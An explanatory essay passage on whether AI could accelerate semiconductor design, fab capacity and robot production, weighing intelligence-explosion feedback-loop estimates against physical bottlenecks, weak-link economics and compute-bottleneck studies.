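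Poor measurement can hide productivity gains for decades, but it can explain a slowdown only if the measurement gets worse. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) tests whether this happened in the United States. Output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. If true growth had stayed at the earlier rate, official figures for 2015 must have left out at least $2.7 trillion of output.

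Syverson looked for evidence of this missing output. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used a lot of IT. The highest published estimate of the benefits people get from free internet services was less than a third of the missing output. IT industries would also have had to grow several times as fast as reported to account for even a modest share of it. Syverson's evidence makes mismeasurement an unlikely explanation for most of the slowdown, but it does not show that the official figures capture everything computers do for people.

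### What would have happened without chips

Robert Fogel built a careful comparison with a world that never existed in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had called railways indispensable. Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the farm goods of 1890 by water and wagon:

saving = quantity shipped × (cost without railways − cost with railways)

Fogel's estimate of the cost of doing without railways included slower journeys, lost cargo and storage for the months when canals froze. He also assumed that Americans would have built more canals and better roads. He calculated that railways saved about 2.7 percent of national output on shipping farm goods. Critics replied that this left out passengers and the industries that grew up around railways, but few historians have since called railways indispensable.

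A fair test of chips would likewise compare them with the best alternative. Without integrated circuits, engineers would have kept improving separate transistors and magnetic memory. Computing had been getting cheaper for decades before the first chip, so part of the later fall in its price might have happened anyway.

However, Fogel's formula would overstate the gain from cheaper computing if it used today's quantity. Miller estimates that the cost of processing or storing a piece of data has fallen about a billionfold since 1960. At the old price, today's computing would cost a billion times what people now pay, and nobody would buy that much. The gain depends on what each use is worth to the buyer. If a 1 percent lower price leads people to use 1 percent more computing, a billionfold fall is worth about 21 times their yearly spending on it. If they use 1.5 percent more, the fall is worth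 only about twice their spending, because more of the computing goes to uses they would have given up at a slightly higher price. Nobody can measure demand over such a wide range of prices, so any estimate of the total value of chips is very uncertain.

A narrower question is what would have happened if chips had improved more slowly. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, the cost falls about 1,000-fold over 20 years when generations arrive every two years, but only about 100-fold when they arrive every three. Transistors on the slower schedule are then about ten times as expensive, a cost the faster schedule reached about seven years earlier.

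The effect on growth would depend on how quickly firms could use the better chips. If they needed years to reorganise anyway, as the factories David studied did, slower chips might have done them little harm at first. Thompson's study of firms whose software could not use extra processor cores suggests that the losses were larger once firms relied on faster chips.

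## Whether AI can speed up the hardware cycle

AI can shorten design more easily than any other stage of the hardware manufacturing cycle, because engineers do nearly all of that work on computers. They already use AI for it, as OpenAI did for Jalapeño. Making wafers, machines and buildings takes time however good the plans are. Researchers disagree about how far AI could reduce those delays, and about whether better chips and better AI could then speed up each other's progress, making growth ever faster.

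### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help produce more capable AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improving AI models and how developers train them | About three months to train a leading model | 50% |
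| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring improvements into fabs and make enough chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running fabs, with robots doing the physical work | Years to build new fabs | 80% |

They expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can generate the training data themselves and test the results on a computer. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices, and many experiments need real equipment. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots.

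A delay of "many months" is about right for a new Nvidia design, which TSMC can make on machines it already has, but too short for a new process generation, which takes TSMC five to seven years. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that chip design moves much faster than ASML's research, which produces new machines that fabs must then install. They expect advances in chip design to come first and produce better AI, which would then find ways to shorten the research and installation.

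### When a loop accelerates

A feedback loop can also grow steadily or fade. Suppose 200 machines produce 20 units of output a year, and their owner turns a tenth of that output into two new machines. The stock of machines grows by 1 percent. Once there are 400 machines, 1 percent growth takes four new ones. If output has doubled to 40 units, a tenth of it supplies those four and growth stays at 1 percent. If output has tripled to 60, a tenth supplies six and growth rises to 1.5 percent.

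The test is therefore how many times output doubles when total input doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, call this number r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For research, total input is all the work done so far.

For software, the evidence puts r close to the dividing line. Past research gives an r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. One estimate for AI software as a whole is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so a probability of about 50 percent is reasonable.

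For chip technology, r has recently been about 5. The figures from Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity give the same result. Transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8 percent, a ratio of about 5. Although each doubling of transistors needed more researchers than the last, transistor counts still doubled about five times for every doubling of researchers.

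Davidson and colleagues then lower r to 3, because AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60 percent of research inputs. Better chips also allow more capable models, which might double r to 6. They then lower it to about 4, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. They lower it somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect it to be comfortably above 1.

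For chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1, while scarce raw materials could lower it.

When several loops run together, their r values add up. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and 90 percent for all three. These are rough judgements that assume AI has already taken over the work, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down. The test also does not show how fast a loop starts. A loop with an r of 2 could still need ten years for its first doubling.

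### If AI halved design time

Going from a chip's specification to its first use takes about 23 months in a fast case and 52 in a slow one. Suppose AI halved the design time and changed nothing else.

| | Fast case (months) | Slow case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design now | 12 | 24 |
| Whole cycle now | 23 | 52 |
| Whole cycle with half the design time | 17 | 40 |
| Reduction | 26% | 23% |

The fabs would make the same number of chips each year, because they would still process the same number of wafers. A repeat order for an existing chip would also take as long as before.

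Each new design would arrive 6 to 12 months earlier, though. If computing power per dollar kept improving by 45 percent a year, buyers would get 20 to 45 percent more for their money at any given date. This is a one-off gain, and it assumes that the foundry has the process and the capacity ready.

Growth would stay faster only if companies released improved chips more often. Suppose a company takes 36 months per chip, including 24 for design, and staggers three projects so that it releases a chip every 12 months. If AI halved the design time, each project would take 24 months, and the same three teams could release a chip every eight months. If each chip were still 45 percent better than the last, the annual improvement would rise from 45 to about 75 percent (1.45^1.5 ≈ 1.75). In practice, each chip would probably be a smaller improvement unless AI also supplied new ideas faster. Designers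 would still get a new process generation only about every three years.

### Physical limits in the fab

Engineers trying to raise yield can test changes on finished wafers only about four times a year, because wafers take about 90 days to make. AI can analyse the results in minutes and choose a better next experiment, so engineers may learn more from each round, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the wafers.

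Simulation could replace some of these rounds, but not yet most of them, because a small change in one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only when a fab makes large numbers of wafers. Engineers also test reliability by running new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that develop slowly, and analysing the data faster does not make those faults appear sooner. Construction has fixed delays too, since concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength.

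AI could get more from existing fabs by reducing the time wafers spend waiting. In the imaginary fab at 90 percent utilisation, wafers took 84 days to finish, including 54 days of waiting. If better scheduling and maintenance halved the irregularity in the work, the total would fall to 57 days. Or the manager could keep the total at 84 days and run the fab at about 95 percent utilisation, which would add 5 percent to output.

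Better yields could add more, but this gain is also limited. If 82 percent of a large AI chip's dies already work, a perfect yield would produce only 22 percent more working dies. The gain would be much larger early in the life of a process, when most large dies fail.

In a forum post, an engineer who builds AI systems for a chip fab took such limits into account and estimated that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of manufacturing capacity by 20 to 30 percent over two to three years. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent, so capacity after three years would be only 8 to 11 percent higher than without such AI. Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly all the work inside a fab except maintenance and repair.

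In one place, the post mistakenly gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter, which is roughly what ASML makes in a year. It uses the correct figure when it discusses the bottleneck. The error does not undermine the argument, which depends on ASML being slow to expand, and the correct figure makes the machines four times as scarce.

Its baseline is a bigger weakness. ASML's plans to expand show that strong demand alone can speed up growth. The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent a guess, and it covers only the number of chips, not improvements in their design. The estimate is plausible for the first few years, but it gives little reason to expect the same limits after ten years.

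### Factories that build factories

Over a longer period, AI might help build more factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that this could begin before robots can replace human workers. AI would watch people work through cameras and microphones, advise them and coordinate whole factories. Forethought multiplies three possible gains:

More productive workers would multiply physical output by 2, better-run firms by 3, and office workers moving to manual jobs by another 2. Together, these would multiply output by 12, or roughly 10.

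A later summary, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that this could happen "within a few years".

The first factor comes from the best workers in a firm producing 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the second from the best firms being about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying the two probably counts some gains twice, since good firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Some firms also do better because of their machines or products, which other firms can't match just by giving their workers better advice. The estimate applies least well to advanced chips, because TSMC is already one of the world's best manufacturers and its output depends more on machines than on how fast people work.

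In the next stage, robots would build factories that make more robots. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the stock of robots and other equipment could double about once a year.

The first method compares what factories produce with what their equipment is worth. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought's text has billions, which must be a typo.) If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks AI control could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

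The second method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If the robot worked day and night, and twice as well as an average worker, it could do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building the extra factories would lengthen the payback time to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour would shorten it to about one year.

Both methods treat factories as similar, but a fab takes far longer to build than most. A constant delay in delivering chips doesn't change the growth rate when outside demand drives growth, but a delay lowers the rate when factories build factories, because an unfinished factory cannot start building the next one.

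Suppose each working factory starts one copy of itself every year.

| Years to finish a copy | Growth in the number of factories per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 47% | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 32% | 2.5 years |

If building a fab and bringing it to full output took three to five years, as it does for TSMC, the number would double about every two to two and a half years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit in a model of AI research, where the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other once research is productive enough.

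The physicist Damon Binder has since made a longer case for an industrial explosion, discussed in Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A commenter on the interview objected that Binder's analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The same objection applies to Forethought's estimates.

### How fast robot production is growing

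Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, looked at present-day factories and suppliers.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

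Production of humanoid robots is growing fast from a very small base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production of industrial robot arms, which already do a lot of useful work, is growing far more slowly.

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In comparable wartime cases, demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. For example, American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. If a similar surge in demand for robots began at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

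The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. A robot factory can be built in six to nine months in China.

These projections do not directly test Forethought's estimate, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots. But the projections show how long it might take for robots building robots to matter. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million humanoids that each did the work of three people would add at most about 3 percent to the world's manual labour. Even if robots multiplied rapidly, fabs, mines and EUV machines might not multiply at the same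 pace.

### Weak links

Some economists expect the tasks that AI cannot do to hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done:

output = (sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if some tasks are done infinitely well, because the other tasks limit it. Jones and Tonetti call those limiting tasks weak links and set σ at 0.3.

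They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, and on the share of business income that goes to computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but that share has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. We would expect this if σ is small, because each extra unit of computing power is then worth much less when computing power is plentiful. The data come from a 2024 release, so they leave out most of the AI investment boom.

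Automation still matters a great deal in Jones and Tonetti's model, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

In their model, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as before. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, though not until around 2060. These results are preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links.

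The same assumption would greatly weaken the chip technology loop. When Davidson and colleagues reduce r from 5 to 3, they implicitly assume that extra thinking always helps, even if laboratories get no new equipment. If thinking makes up 60 percent of inputs, a thousand times as many researchers would then raise total research effort 63-fold (1,000^0.6). If σ is 0.3 instead, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise it by only about 48 percent. With σ still at 0.3, effort would rise 2.7-fold if AI and robots could supply 90 percent of the inputs without limit, and 7.2-fold if they could supply 99 percent.

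Nobody has measured σ for chip research, and it could be higher than 0.3 because good researchers can learn more from the same equipment. The calculation also doesn't account for moving people and money to the remaining tasks. But the gap between 48 percent and 63-fold shows how much the 65 percent probability depends on one untested assumption.

Weak links matter less if AI removes them quickly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a much faster acceleration. AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further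 tasks fast enough.

### Can AI researchers replace computing power?

AI companies could avoid waiting for the hardware cycle if better software let them keep improving AI on the chips they already have. But software research also needs chips, because researchers test ideas by training models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

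They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and they estimated how strongly companies responded:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

They also allowed for lasting differences between companies and estimated σ at 2.58, so when wages rose by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28 percent more compute per employee. A σ above 1 means researchers and compute can largely replace each other, so a software explosion would be possible without new chips.

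In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Models have grown so fast that these experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimated σ in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments achieves nothing, so the supply of chips still limits software progress.

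The data are not good enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. They took it from a report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

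Whitfill and Wu contributed to a later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It directly estimates whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. This would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

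Anthropic's models gained about 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. Even a fourfold increase would be only about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or more researchers.

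### Where the two sides part

The two sides mostly agree about the next few years of factory building. Davidson and colleagues also expect chip production to be the last loop to start and to have the longest delays. Most of the dispute is about what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research.

It is still unclear how well AI can predict the result of a manufacturing change without making the wafers. The fab engineer considers accurate prediction implausible because too many steps interact, but would change position if AI achieved it. It is also unclear how much hardware research speeds up when only the number of researchers grows. A chip company could test this by giving some teams far more AI help than others but the same laboratory equipment.

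The engineer would also reconsider if AI helped ASML increase its supply of EUV machines from 65 to more than 200 a year within two years, which would be easier for the public to check. ASML's most ambitious published plan would bring it to about 110 in 2028.
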